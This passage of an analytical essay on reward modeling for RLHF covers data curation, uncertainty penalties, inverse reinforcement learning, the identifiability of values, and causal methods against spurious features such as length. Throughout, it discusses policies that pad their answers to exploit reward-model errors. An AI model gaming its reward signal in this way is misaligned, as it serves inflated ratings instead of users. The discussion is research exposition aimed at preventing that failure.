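On the hard part of RM-Bench, the wrong answer has the more attractive style. An earlier Skywork model, trained on about 80,000 pairs, got 49.3% of these cases right, no better than chance. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports 42.4% for a different language model trained on the same data. The 40-million-pair model, built on the same language model as the earlier Skywork one, gets 93.5%. Better data almost removed the spurious effect of style, with no change to the loss and no component designed to detect style.

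More data alone didn't achieve this. When Liu, Zeng and colleagues added 12 million unchecked pairs, the reward model did no better than their initial model. Their method began with people checking a small set of comparisons. Language models then labeled many more, guided by similar examples that people had labeled. To decide which pairs to label next, the researchers looked for ones resembling the reward model's mistakes. They retrieved eight similar pairs when the model gave the response people preferred a probability p of 0.5 or less, and 8(1 − p), rounded up, when p was higher. For a pair like the February one, with p at 0.69, they would retrieve three.

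Human checking mattered most, and its benefit depended on how people did it. In an experiment on one round of the process, raters who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the reward model's average score from 71.0 to 71.4. Raters who also had notes on the task and on what a good answer should contain raised it to 72.1. Those who followed the full protocol, which required a search engine for factual claims and a test run for code, raised it to 74.2. So an understanding of what makes a response good contributed to this success, but it went into the labels, and the reward model only had to predict them. Language models produced most of the labels for the 40 million pairs.

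Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, trained models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on a cheaper source of human judgments, the votes on answers at the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. The training data contained 15 million pairs of answers. Loss on tests that contain deliberately flawed answers fell steadily as the data and models grew. Larger models also improved on more of the tests whose questions have checkable answers. A model trained only on the site's mathematics section did about as well on general preferences as one trained on the whole site, so what it learned wasn't specific to mathematics.

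On tests of subjective preference, however, there was no clear improvement. The researchers suggest that their models became more neutral about style as they got larger, while some of the people and AI judges behind those tests like long, rich answers. A developer who wants to match those judges should teach the model to reward style again, but one who thinks the judges are wrong about style should welcome the mismatch.

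Larger models may help less than better data. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that reward models that output only a score led at 7 to 8 billion parameters but improved little when scaled up to 70 billion, while critique-writing models improved more with size.

### Coping with unfamiliar responses

As training changes the policy, its responses become less like the ones people rated. The simplest remedy is to collect ratings of the new responses and retrain the reward model. If the policy has started padding its answers, raters can compare padded and plain answers, and their choices will show whether they like the padding without anyone having to work out why.

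This takes time and money. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, say that retraining the whole reward model at every step requires too much computation. Their method feeds the policy's internal activity into the reward model and updates only a small part of that model. It raised the policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares answers, by 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points over the same training method without this addition. But the updates use no new human labels. For each prompt, the method treats the response the reward model scored highest as the winner and the one it scored lowest as the loser. If the reward model overrates padded answers, these updates could strengthen the error.

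Another approach is to lower scores that are uncertain. An ensemble is a set of reward models trained separately, for example from different random starting points. Suppose three of them give a padded answer 3.0, 2.8 and 0.2, and a plain answer 1.7, 1.6 and 1.5. The padded answer has the higher average, 2.0 against 1.6. Subtracting 0.4 standard deviations from each average gives 1.49 and 1.57, so the plain answer now ranks higher. The developer doesn't need to know why the third model scored the padded answer so low. But if all three models were trained on the same misleading comparisons, they may all score the wrong answer higher, and the penalty won't correct the error.

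Wang, He and colleagues get a similar signal from a single model that produces a range of possible scores for each response. When they set aside the least certain 30% of verdicts, accuracy on RMB's helpfulness pairs rose from 80.8% to 88.1%. A developer could send the uncertain cases to human raters. When the model had to choose every time, subtracting 0.4 standard deviations from each score improved accuracy by less than 0.4 percentage points.

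Developers can also limit how far the new policy moves from the reference policy. Suppose one in every 1,000 responses from the reference policy is a padded, wrong answer that the reward model overrates. If the new policy's KL divergence from the reference policy, measured with natural logarithms, is at most 1, such answers can make up at most about 22% of its output. Best-of-N sampling can return one of these answers only if it draws one, and the chance of drawing at least one is about 0.4% with four draws and 39% with 500. These limits hold whatever mistakes the reward model makes, but they also limit rare responses that are unusually good.

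### When prediction is enough

Prediction is enough for training a policy if the ratings reflect what the designers want and the training data cover what the policy will produce.

One measure of coverage is the smallest number C such that the policy never produces any response more than C times as often as it appears in the training data. Any pair of the policy's responses is then at most C² times as common as in the data, so the reward model's error rate on those pairs is at most C² times its held-out error rate. With a held-out error of 5% and C = 2, that limit is 20%. With C = 5 it is 125%, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 100%. Collecting new ratings of the policy's own responses brings C back toward 1, and limiting how much the policy changes slows the growth of C. For a kind of response that never appears in the data, no finite C exists, and held-out accuracy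 gives no guarantee.

The other condition is harder to check, because a reward model can predict mistaken ratings perfectly. One way to meet it is to improve the ratings. Steinhardt and Evans discuss the idea that people's choices better reflect their values when they have had time to think, consult experts or try out the options. If so, predicting those choices would be enough. The Skywork protocol is a modest step in this direction. A rater who has to look up the leap-year rule will reject a long answer that gives 29, so the reward model has no mistake to copy. This works less well for questions whose answers nobody can look up, or for responses too long or technical for raters to check even with help.

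Raters also have to agree on what they want. In one dataset that Wang, He and colleagues examined, raters preferred different responses in 46% of the pairs. Developers often remove such cases. For their dataset, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues dropped the 10% of pairs with the most scattered ratings and the 22% with no clear winner. A standard measure of agreement, on which 1 is perfect, rose from 0.49 to 0.88. The remaining choices are easier to predict, but a policy will still produce responses that people disagree about, and the reward model will have to score them.

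## The case for inferring the values behind ratings

A reward model that predicts ratings perfectly reproduces every mistake the raters share, including those even careful raters can't avoid. The alternative is to infer what the raters wanted.

A rater might value accurate answers but not know the leap-year rule. A reward model that kept this value and discarded the rater's mistaken belief could score a long, wrong answer about February 2100 below a short, correct one, even though the rater would have chosen the long one. It would then be estimating how good a response actually is rather than how it would be rated, at least if the raters' values are the ones developers want the policy to serve.

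### From behavior to a reward function

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, defined the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behavior. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which finds a good policy for a given reward function. The researcher specifies the states a person can be in, the actions open to them, and a transition function giving the probability that an action leads from one state to another. For a driver, the states are positions of the car, the actions are movements of the wheel and pedals, and the transition function describes how the car responds.

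For a rater, the state is a prompt with two responses, and the action is choosing one of them. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to these choices is therefore a very simple case of the inverse problem, in which each decision has one step and the rater errs only at random.

Ng and Russell argue for inferring a reward function instead of copying behavior because the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", a line quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*. A record of someone's turns on the way to work doesn't help when the road closes, but a planner given the goal of arriving quickly and safely can find another route. Similarly, a rater's wish for accuracy should still apply after a policy starts padding its answers.

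Steinhardt and Evans write the inference in Bayesian form. For a reward function R and a record of actions a₁ to aₙ in states s₁ to sₙ,

P(R | record) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × … × P(aₙ | sₙ, R)

The prior, P(R), is how plausible these values were before anyone looked at the record. Each of the other factors is the probability that a person with values R would take that action in that state. These factors are the behavioral model, which the researcher has to assume.

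The assumed behavioral model can decide the result. For example, a rater picks a long, wrong answer about leap years over a short, correct one. The rater values either accuracy or thoroughness, with equal prior probability. A rater who values thoroughness would make this choice 95% of the time. Under one behavioral model, every rater knows the leap-year rule, so a rater who values accuracy would make it only 5% of the time. Under another, half the raters don't know the rule, and those who value accuracy but don't know it pick the long answer 85% of the time. The table gives the probability that the rater values thoroughness as evidence is added.

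| Behavioral model | After one such choice | After three | After the rater learns the rule and picks the short answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every rater knows the rule | 95% | 99.99% | 99.7% |
| Half the raters know the rule | 68% | 74% | 13% |

The data are the same in both rows, but the rater's change of mind looks like a rare slip under the first model and is strong evidence under the second that the rater wanted accuracy all along.

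### Alice, the dull job and the smoker

Steinhardt and Evans tested what happens when the behavioral model leaves out a common human failing. In their example, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Each day she can work, which lowers her utility by 1 but later brings a reward R for finishing, or relax, which leaves her utility unchanged. The reward shrinks slightly with each day of delay, so a rational person would do the task on the first day or not at all, but Alice does it on the last day.

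One of the two models fitted to this record treats Alice as rational apart from random noise, and estimates the size of that noise along with R. After six days of waiting, the model assigns a high probability to R being less than 1, which means that Alice doesn't care enough about the task to do it. When she finishes it on the last day, the estimate of R returns to roughly where it began, even though she cared enough to finish. This is because only heavy noise can account for the whole sequence under this model, and very noisy behavior is weak evidence of anyone's values.

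The second model allows for hyperbolic discounting, in which people weigh the present far more heavily than the near future. A hyperbolic discounter divides the value of any effort or reward d days away by 1 + kd. With k = 1, work that counts as 1 unit of effort today counts as only 0.5 if it is a day away, so every morning Alice plans to do it tomorrow. On the last day she can't put it off any longer, and she does it. Under this model, the probability that Alice doesn't care never becomes high.

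A rater who always takes length as a sign of quality creates the same difficulty. A model that allows only for random mistakes by raters has to treat this habit either as something the rater values or as noise.

Their other example shows how the theory that predicts best can be wrong about a person's values. Someone does a dull job for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. The theory that this person enjoys dull work predicts 99% of their actions. A theory that has the goal right but misjudges two of the days predicts only 98%, so a researcher who picks the more accurate theory will pick the wrong one. The error shows up when someone offers the person a shortcut to the goal, because the first theory predicts that they will turn it down and carry on with the dull work.

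With ratings, the 99 days are the pairs in which the longer answer is also the correct one.

One could object that details of the behavior would reveal the goal. A student cramming for an exam reads differently from someone reading for pleasure, so a model with the right goal should predict those details better. Steinhardt and Evans find this reasonable but not reassuring, because crude language models outperformed ones with the right grammatical structure for a long time. They suggest finding the predictions that depend most on the person's values, such as what they do about the shortcut, and focusing on getting those right.

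The form of the data can also make people's values hard to infer. Inferring one person's long-term aims would take a long record of that person's behavior, but datasets often contain only a little behavior from each of many people. Steinhardt and Evans compare this to opinion polls that question a fresh sample each time. If a candidate gains two points after a speech, such polls can't show whether 2% of voters switched to the candidate or 6% switched to them and 4% switched away. A preference dataset that pools choices without recording who made them similarly hides disagreements between raters.

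Testing a model in many different situations, as Steinhardt proposes, would show that the theory about dull work is wrong, because the shortcut is one of those situations. But such testing wouldn't always be enough. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if there were a treatment that worked for everyone, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks or expects to relapse anyway. The theory that Bob values smoking correctly predicts his behavior in a wide range of imagined situations. Yet most people would not want Bob's AI assistant to offer him cigarettes at random moments, because they think he is addicted. They base this judgment on experience of addiction that is hard to write down as a formal assumption.

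### Opposite values, identical choices

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that, without such assumptions, no algorithm can separate people's values from their biases using behavior alone. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a "planner" that turns a reward function into behavior. The planner contains all the person's rationality, ignorance and bias. The algorithm observes only the resulting behavior, p(R).

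Suppose a rater always picks the longer answer. In one pair only the longer answer is correct, and in another only the shorter one is. All the descriptions below predict these choices, but they differ on which answer in the second pair would serve the rater.

| What the rater values | How the rater chooses | Better answer in the second pair |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Takes length as a sign of accuracy and picks what seems best | The short, correct one |
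| Inaccuracy | Takes length as a sign of accuracy and picks what seems worst | The long, wrong one |
| Length | Picks the best | The long, wrong one |
| Brevity | Picks the worst | The short, correct one |
| Nothing | Picks the longer answer regardless of value | Neither |

The rater who values inaccuracy has the opposite values and the opposite planner from the one who values accuracy. For any planner p, let −p be the planner for which −p(R) = p(−R), so that it responds to each reward function as p would to its negative. Then −p(−R) = p(R), so reversing both the values and the planner always gives the original behavior. Further observation doesn't help, because the proof already assumes that the algorithm is given what the person would do in every state.

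When many theories fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the planner and the reward function. By this measure, the mirror image is about as simple as the original, since it only adds two minus signs. Some absurd descriptions are even simpler. Any complete description has to reproduce the person's behavior, so its program can't be much shorter than a program for that behavior. Describing the person as valuing nothing and just behaving this way takes a program hardly any longer than that, and so does describing them as valuing doing exactly what they do.

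A sensible description probably needs more information, because it has to specify each bias. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A full description of those people would have to include the size of this effect and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue this part informally and state it as a conjecture. Their results also depend on the programming language, since one could invent a language that expresses the true description in a single character, though they argue that no reasonable language would do so.

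Getting the reward function wrong can lead to high regret, which is the reward a policy loses compared with the best policy. If every reward function remains possible, then for any policy an AI system follows, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret any policy could have.

Developers can easily rule out the strangest descriptions of raters, such as that they love errors and always choose against their own wishes. It is harder to tell whether a rater values accuracy and takes length as a sign of it, or simply values length. The difference matters a great deal when a policy has learned to pad its answers. Assuming that people are roughly sensible doesn't settle the question, because both kinds of rater are ordinary people. Developers also need some specific knowledge about what raters know and how they read.

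### Which errors in the behavioral model are harmless

No behavioral model will ever be exactly right, so it matters how much error the inference can tolerate. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked this out for the models researchers use most. They extended the analysis in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), where they also asked what each model could recover if it were true. All these results assume unlimited data.

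In the simplest model, people always act optimally. In the second, Boltzmann rationality, they take an action with probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the total reward they can expect if they take the action and then behave optimally. When the choice is between two responses and nothing happens afterwards, this is the Bradley–Terry formula with reliability β. In the third, maximal causal entropy, people seek reward plus a bonus for being unpredictable.

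If people behave as the Boltzmann-rational or maximal causal entropy model assumes, their behavior identifies the reward function closely enough to rank every policy correctly in the environment where the researcher observed them. If people are perfectly optimal, their behavior reveals which policies are best but almost never how the others compare. Random mistakes therefore help show how strong a preference is. A rater who always picks A over B shows only that A is better, while one who picks A 69% of the time also shows roughly how much better, if the assumed noise model is right.

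Even when the behavioral model is correct, the learned reward function may not carry over to new conditions. Suppose someone can have 3 today or 4 tomorrow, and counts tomorrow's rewards at half their size. Waiting is worth 2 to them, so they take the 3. Under a second reward function, deciding to wait gives 5 today and −6 tomorrow. Waiting is again worth 5 − 3 = 2, so this person's choices in this situation can't distinguish the two functions. But an AI system that counts tomorrow's rewards at 90% would wait under the first function, where waiting is worth 3.6, and take the 3 under the second, where waiting is worth −0.4.

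Skalse and Abate proved that this problem is general. If the discount rate or the consequences of actions change even slightly, some reward functions that fit the old behavior perfectly will lead to the wrong policies. This qualifies Ng and Russell's claim about transfer. A person's true reward function may well carry over to new environments, but one that merely fits their behavior is not guaranteed to.

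The next table shows what happens when the behavioral model itself is wrong.

| Error in the behavioral model | Effect on the learned reward function |
|---|---|
| Wrong level of noise in a Boltzmann-rational or maximal causal entropy model | None on the ranking of policies |
| Assuming Boltzmann rationality when the noise has another form, but the best action is still the most likely | The best policies are still right, though the ranking of the rest may be wrong |
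| Wrong discount rate, even slightly | No guarantee |
| Wrong account of what actions lead to, even slightly | No guarantee |
| Assuming perfect optimality when people fall short of it | No guarantee |

Suppose developers assume that raters make more mistakes when two responses are close in quality, but raters actually have a 10% chance of error in every comparison. Raters still choose the best response most often, so the learned reward function still ranks it highest.

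Skalse and Abate also found that a slight change in behavior can correspond to a complete reversal of values. Their proof relies on people who are nearly indifferent. Someone who picks A 50.1% of the time behaves almost the same as someone who picks it 49.9% of the time, though their preferences are opposite. Skalse and Abate expect such cases to be unlikely in practice. Their theorems show that accurate inference can't be guaranteed, but not how often it fails. They cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong behavioral models led to large errors in the inferred rewards, but the errors shrank as the models improved.

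The results on discounting also matter less for chatbots than for AI agents, because a rater comparing two finished answers has no later rewards to discount. If the rater is instead comparing the first half-hour of two attempts at a long programming task, the rating depends on what the rater expects to happen next.

When raters compare two responses, noise is harmless as long as they choose the better one more often than not. Sun and colleagues' argument for prediction makes nearly the same assumption. So wherever a crude behavioral model can find the better response, a plain predictor with enough data would find it too. Inferring values is more useful when most raters choose the worse response, for example because they don't know the leap-year rule. But then it works only if the behavioral model describes their mistake correctly.

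### Supplying what behavior leaves out

Armstrong and Mindermann don't despair over their result. People judge one another's values and lapses all the time, and their judgments often agree. Since behavior can't be the source of this agreement, people must share what the paper calls "normative assumptions" about what someone might want and what counts as roughly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann hope a small set of these assumptions would be enough to infer the rest from data. For example, an algorithm could start by assuming that people are noisily rational, then adjust the planner to fit their systematic errors.

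It is less clear whose assumptions to use. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behavior. In another, people disagreed about which choice in a puzzle was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A developer who writes down what counts as a rater's mistake takes a side in such disagreements.

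Developers can get some of the missing information from tasks whose goals they already know. If they know the reward function R and can see the behavior, the only unknown is the planner, the process that turns R into behavior. They can then apply what they learn about people's mistakes to tasks where the values or the right answers are unknown.

To learn how raters make mistakes, developers could mix in questions that have checkable answers. Suppose that on these questions, 95% of raters pick the longer response when it is right and 60% pick it when it is wrong. On a new question that nobody can check, 60 out of 100 raters pick the longer response. A model that predicts ratings gives it the higher score because most raters prefer it. But 60 votes is typical for a longer response that is wrong, while one that is right would get about 95. A model that infers the values behind the ratings would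 therefore rank the shorter response higher, and that ranking is correct if raters make the same mistakes on both kinds of question.

That condition is hard to verify. Questions whose answers nobody can check are probably harder than the rest, and raters may rely on length even more when they don't understand the subject. The biases are also hard to learn. Shah and colleagues tried learning the behavioral model and the reward function in separate steps and, according to Skalse and Abate, concluded that the approach faces significant practical challenges.

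Another option is to model what the person knew. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who walks to a café that has already closed. An algorithm that assumes the person had full knowledge will infer that they wanted a walk, while one that allows for ignorance can infer that they wanted a drink. If someone takes a drug that doesn't work, they may believe that it works, or have picked up the wrong pill, or want the side effects. Each explanation implies something different about their preferences.

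To include this in the Bayesian formula, replace the probability of a choice given R with an average over the beliefs b the person might hold:

P(choice | R) = sum over b of P(b) × P(choice | R, b)

The second row of the table about the rater who may not know the leap-year rule uses this formula with two possible beliefs. Developers could estimate P(b) from what the interface showed the rater, how long the rater spent, and whether they opened a cited source. If a rater never opened the source, their choice is weak evidence of how much they care whether the citation is accurate.

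Some failures of knowledge are harder to model. Steinhardt and Evans mention a person who keeps forgetting their passwords and resetting them. Standard models don't capture which strings of characters people forget and which they remember, so an algorithm might infer that this person likes resetting passwords.

### Making raters fit the model

All these methods are meant to bring the behavioral model closer to the raters. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) instead designed instructions and interfaces that bring raters closer to the model. They aimed to change how people turn their values into choices without changing the values.

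Participants compared short drives by a delivery vehicle on a grid. Each move normally subtracts 1 point, a coin adds 1, and reaching the destination adds 50. Participants learned these rewards beforehand, so the researchers knew what everyone was supposed to value. The researchers considered two rules for judging a drive. Partial return adds up the points collected so far, while regret measures how far the driver's decisions fell short of the best ones available. For instance, a vehicle that picks up a coin while driving away from the destination gets −2 over three moves, while one that heads straight for the destination without reaching it gets −3. Partial return favors the first vehicle, and regret favors the second.

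The researchers tried to influence participants' choices in four ways: showing them the relevant number for each drive, training them to apply the rule, training them on one game before they rated drives in another, and only rewording the question. The table gives the share of choices that agreed with the intended rule, first in the control group and then in the group they tried to influence.

| Method | Partial return | Regret |
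|---|---|---|
| Showing the numbers | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training on a different game | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Rewording the question | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Showing people the numbers isn't possible in real use, because it requires knowing the reward function in advance. Training people is possible and had a clear effect, but participants who learned regret in one game didn't carry it over to another. They also found it harder to concentrate than those who learned partial return, and the researchers suspect fatigue. Rewording the question is the simplest method. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" raised agreement with partial return by about 10 points. Asking which path reflected better decision-making didn't change agreement with regret, which was already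 high.

The effects of wording are also hard to predict. In a version of the game with random events, the researchers wrote a question to promote a third rule, which judges a drive by how much it changed the outcome the driver could expect. The question had no significant effect on agreement with that rule, but by one of their measures it moved people significantly toward the regret rule.

The first experiment had around 40 people per group, but the groups in the others had only nine or ten. The researchers also excluded many participants who misunderstood the task or weren't paying attention, including 33 of the 60 in the main rewording experiment. The difference between partial return and regret largely disappears for single chatbot answers, so these particular rules matter mainly for tasks with many steps.

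Better agreement usually led to better reward functions, but not always. Participants trained in partial return followed that rule much more closely, yet the reward functions fitted to their choices led to near-optimal driving less often than the control group's. This happened because too few of the pairs they compared included one drive that reached the destination early and one that was still going. Without such pairs, the data can't determine the overall level of the rewards. When the researchers added 50 artificial comparisons of this kind, the results improved for every group.

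Training raters could also distort the values it is supposed to reveal. Everyone in this study knew the rewards, so there was a right answer about what participants should want, whereas real raters bring their own values. When asked how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, people trained in regret averaged 6.3 on a scale from 1 to 7, and people trained in partial return averaged 4.2. The second group still applied the rule, though many of them only partly agreed with it, so a reward function fitted to their choices would partly describe their training.

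## The case for learning which features cause a rating

Developers can explain ratings without working out what raters value. They can ask how a rating would change if one feature of the response changed, for example if someone cut the paragraph about century years from the correct answer about February. They can then check their prediction by making the cut and collecting new ratings.

Once a policy starts padding its answers, it matters whether length causes high ratings or is only associated with them, because the association may no longer hold. A reward model that has learned the effect of length on ratings will reward padding only if padding raises them.

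### Choices that nobody recorded

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, describe the problem in terms of potential outcomes, a framework that statisticians use for experiments such as drug trials. Each patient in a trial has two potential outcomes, one with the drug and one without. The drug's effect on that patient is the difference between the two outcomes, but the doctor sees only one of them.

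With ratings, the treatment is everything the rater sees, which is a prompt x and two responses, y and y′. The outcome L is 1 if the rater prefers y and 0 if they prefer y′. Each rater has a potential outcome L(x; y, y′) for every prompt and pair of responses they could be shown, including responses that no model has written yet. A reward model has to estimate the average of these potential outcomes across raters from the few choices the raters actually made.

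Three assumptions together make this possible. Consistency means that the recorded choice is the rater's potential outcome for the pair they saw. It would fail if a rater's verdict on one pair depended on the pairs they had judged earlier that day. Unconfoundedness means that what raters see is independent of how they would choose. Positivity means that every combination of prompt and responses has some chance of appearing. Then

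E[L(x; y, y′)] = E[L(x; y, y′) | rater saw x, y, y′] = E[L | rater saw x, y, y′]

The first step assumes positivity, meaning that some raters saw the pair, and unconfoundedness, meaning that those raters would choose as the others would. The second step uses consistency to replace a potential outcome with a recorded one. The last expression is an average over the data. Under these assumptions, the observed association is also the causal effect, so if 69% of the raters who saw the February pair picked A, then about 69% of all raters would have picked it.

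### Raters who write their own prompts

Unconfoundedness often fails when people judge the answers to their own questions. In an example from Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, medical experts ask about niche topics and get complex answers full of jargon. They also like such answers more than other people do, so their expertise affects both what they see and what they choose.

Suppose experts write 90% of niche questions and 10% of everyday ones, and laypeople write the rest. Whatever the topic, experts prefer a technical answer to a plain one 80% of the time, and laypeople do 30% of the time. In the data, technical answers win 75% of comparisons on niche questions and 35% on everyday ones. A reward model would learn to score technical answers higher on niche questions. But the topic doesn't affect anyone's preference, so a layperson who asks a niche question still prefers the plain answer 70%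 of the time.

One remedy is for the developer to pool the prompts, assign them to raters at random, and generate responses without regard to who will judge them. Technical answers would then win 55% of the time on both kinds of question, and the false effect of topic would disappear. But neither experts nor laypeople prefer technical answers at that rate, and a policy trained on the average may serve one of the groups badly. Raters would also judge answers to questions they would never ask, and a layperson may not be able to tell whether a technical answer is right.

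The developer can instead record who each rater is and estimate each group's preferences separately. Positivity then has to hold within each group. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar imagine one group of raters who write ordinary requests to test whether an assistant is helpful, and another who try to provoke harmful answers to test whether it is harmless. If the groups' prompts never overlap, the developer can't learn from the data how the first group would judge answers to the second group's prompts.

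### From exact texts to features

Positivity cannot be satisfied in practice for whole texts. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10¹⁵⁰ sequences of 50 words, and even a huge dataset contains almost none of them.

Wibisono and Wang (2026), in *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*, give the example of an instructor who wants a course description that attracts more students. Almost no two courses have the same description, so there is no comparable group from which to measure the effect of any one description. Knowing that effect would also be of little use, since nobody wants every course to have the same description. The instructor needs to know which features of a description raise enrollment, and which of those they can change. They can make the description of a statistics course livelier, for example, but they can't change the course's subject to chemistry.

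Kobalczyk and van der Schaar apply the same idea to ratings. They treat each text as a set of hidden features, or "latent treatments". Some features describe only the prompt, such as its topic. Others describe the response itself, such as its length, or how well it answers the prompt, such as its correctness. They replace the assumption of positivity for exact texts with two others. Latent sufficiency means that the features capture everything in the text that affects the rating. Latent positivity means that every combination of features has some chance of appearing. The model can then use ratings of other answers with the same features to predict the rating of an answer about February 2200 that nobody has rated.

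The model has to keep the prompt's features, even though both responses share them, because they usually change how much the other features matter. For example, the ideal summary is more concise than the ideal piece of creative writing. A prompt feature that added the same amount to each reward would cancel out when the responses are compared.

Latent positivity is a much weaker requirement than positivity for texts, but it can still fail. For example, complete answers are rarely concise, and professional questions rarely get informal replies.

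### Correct or wrong, long or short

Consider a dataset in which every comparison pairs a long, correct answer with a short, wrong one, and raters pick the long, correct answer 88% of the time. Let correctness add a to the reward and length add b. Counting a short, wrong answer as 0, the rewards are:

| | Long | Short |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | a + b | a |
| Wrong | b | 0 |

The data cover only the top left and bottom right cells. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a win rate of 88% means a gap of 2, so a + b = 2. More comparisons of the same kind would make the estimate of this sum more precise but would not show how to divide it between correctness and length.

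| What the model rewards | a | b | Long, correct beats short, wrong | Short, correct beats long, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 2 | 0 | 88% | 88% |
| Both equally | 1 | 1 | 88% | 50% |
| Length only | 0 | 2 | 88% | 12% |
| Correctness, with a penalty for length | 3 | −1 | 88% | 98% |

All four models have the same held-out accuracy. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) uses the same kind of case to prove that ordinary training can't always determine whether a superficial feature affects raters' choices.

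A developer can tell the two models apart with a few judgments of an edited pair, in which the correct answer is cut to "28" and the wrong one gains a paragraph defending 29. If four out of five raters pick 28, their choices are about 400 times as probable under the correctness-only model as under the length-only model. With 100 raters, the developer can estimate both weights. If 73 pick 28, then a − b is about 1, so a is about 1.5 and b about 0.5, each with a margin of error of roughly 0.2.

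This calculation assumes that length adds the same amount to the ratings of correct and wrong answers. If an extra paragraph raises the rating of a wrong answer more, perhaps by making it look researched, there are three independent gaps to estimate, and the comparisons have to link all four combinations of correctness and length.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar want developers to deliberately generate pairs of responses that differ in one feature. In their experiments, stronger correlations between features in training made reward models less accurate on responses where those correlations didn't hold. They add that their assumptions are sufficient but not necessary, and that data from several settings may also help. For instance, length might correlate with correctness in one dataset but not in another.

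### Adding rewrites to the training data

Developers have language models write the counterfactual rewrites, versions of a response with one feature changed and the rest kept as constant as possible, because editing thousands of answers by hand would be slow. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) first ask a language model which attributes, such as factuality or relevance, determine the quality of an answer. The model then rewrites existing answers to improve or worsen one attribute at a time. To worsen the factuality of the long February answer, it might replace 28 with 29 and adjust the reasoning to match. The original and the rewrite form a new training pair, with the original labeled as the winner. Both are long, so length can't account for the label.

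They then reuse pairs of answers under unrelated questions. For example, neither version of the February answer helps someone who asks for a soup recipe, so they label that pair a tie. These ties are meant to train the reward model to ignore other differences between the two versions, including side effects of the rewrite. Finally, the researchers keep only the new pairs that an ordinary reward model scores wrongly or with low confidence, and train on them along with the original data.

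Pairs with a winner get the usual loss. For a tie in which the scores differ by Δ,

tie loss = −½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the two scores are equal. A gap of 0.8 raises it to 0.77, so training pushes the scores together. The method needs no list of spurious features, which is an advantage because nobody can anticipate everything a policy might exploit.

Liu, Xiong and colleagues create new comparisons without rewriting any responses. For each prompt, they take the responses to two other prompts, chosen at random. They label on-topic responses as better than off-topic ones and pairs of off-topic responses as ties, which gives 14 new pairs for every original comparison. If winning responses often use bold text, many losing responses now use it too, so bold text predicts the winner less well.

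However, ties between irrelevant answers are weaker evidence than they seem. A reward model could learn to reward length only when an answer is on topic. It would then fit all the ties and still prefer a long, wrong answer about February to a short, correct one. Swapping responses between prompts also treats any quality that doesn't depend on the prompt as spurious, though clear writing arguably improves almost any answer.

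### Separating features inside the model

Another approach is to change what information the reward model can use. In one design by Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, a network condenses the prompt and response into a representation, which is a list of numbers. One output uses it to predict the choices of raters who care about helpfulness, and another to predict those of raters who care about harmlessness. A second network, the adversary, is trained to predict from the representation which kind of rater judged the response. The first network is trained to make this prediction hard, so that the representation loses information that merely reflects who wrote the prompt. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) splits the representation into a part that determines the reward and a part that should be irrelevant to it.

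Deciding how much of the text a representation should keep is hard. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether polite emails get faster replies, and tries to hold the rest of the email constant. Holding the entire text constant also fixes its politeness, which leaves nothing to compare. Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, solve this by training a network to predict each email's reply time twice, once as if it were polite and once as if it were rude. They use the two predictions in place of the full text. The predictions keep the information that affects reply times and can leave out wording that reveals only whether the email is polite, so the researcher can compare polite and rude emails that are otherwise alike.

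No such design can show that length or correctness is irrelevant in the dataset with two empty cells, because both predict the ratings equally well there. That would require either new comparisons or an assumption from the developer.

### Features missing from the list

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar concede that nobody can list every feature that affects ratings. If the list omits one that tends to accompany a listed feature, the estimates will be wrong. For example, the paragraph defending 29 makes the answer longer, but it also gives a reason, and raters may be responding to the reason. If so, a policy that pads its answers with empty phrases would gain less in ratings than the estimated effect of length.

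Showing texts to raters at random doesn't solve this. It makes the groups of raters comparable, but a text with one feature may still differ from a text without it in many other ways. Fong and Grimmer show in *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments* that these other features can confound the one under study. A developer who suspects a particular feature can test it separately, for example by adding filler to some answers and reasons to others, but this works only for features that someone has thought of.

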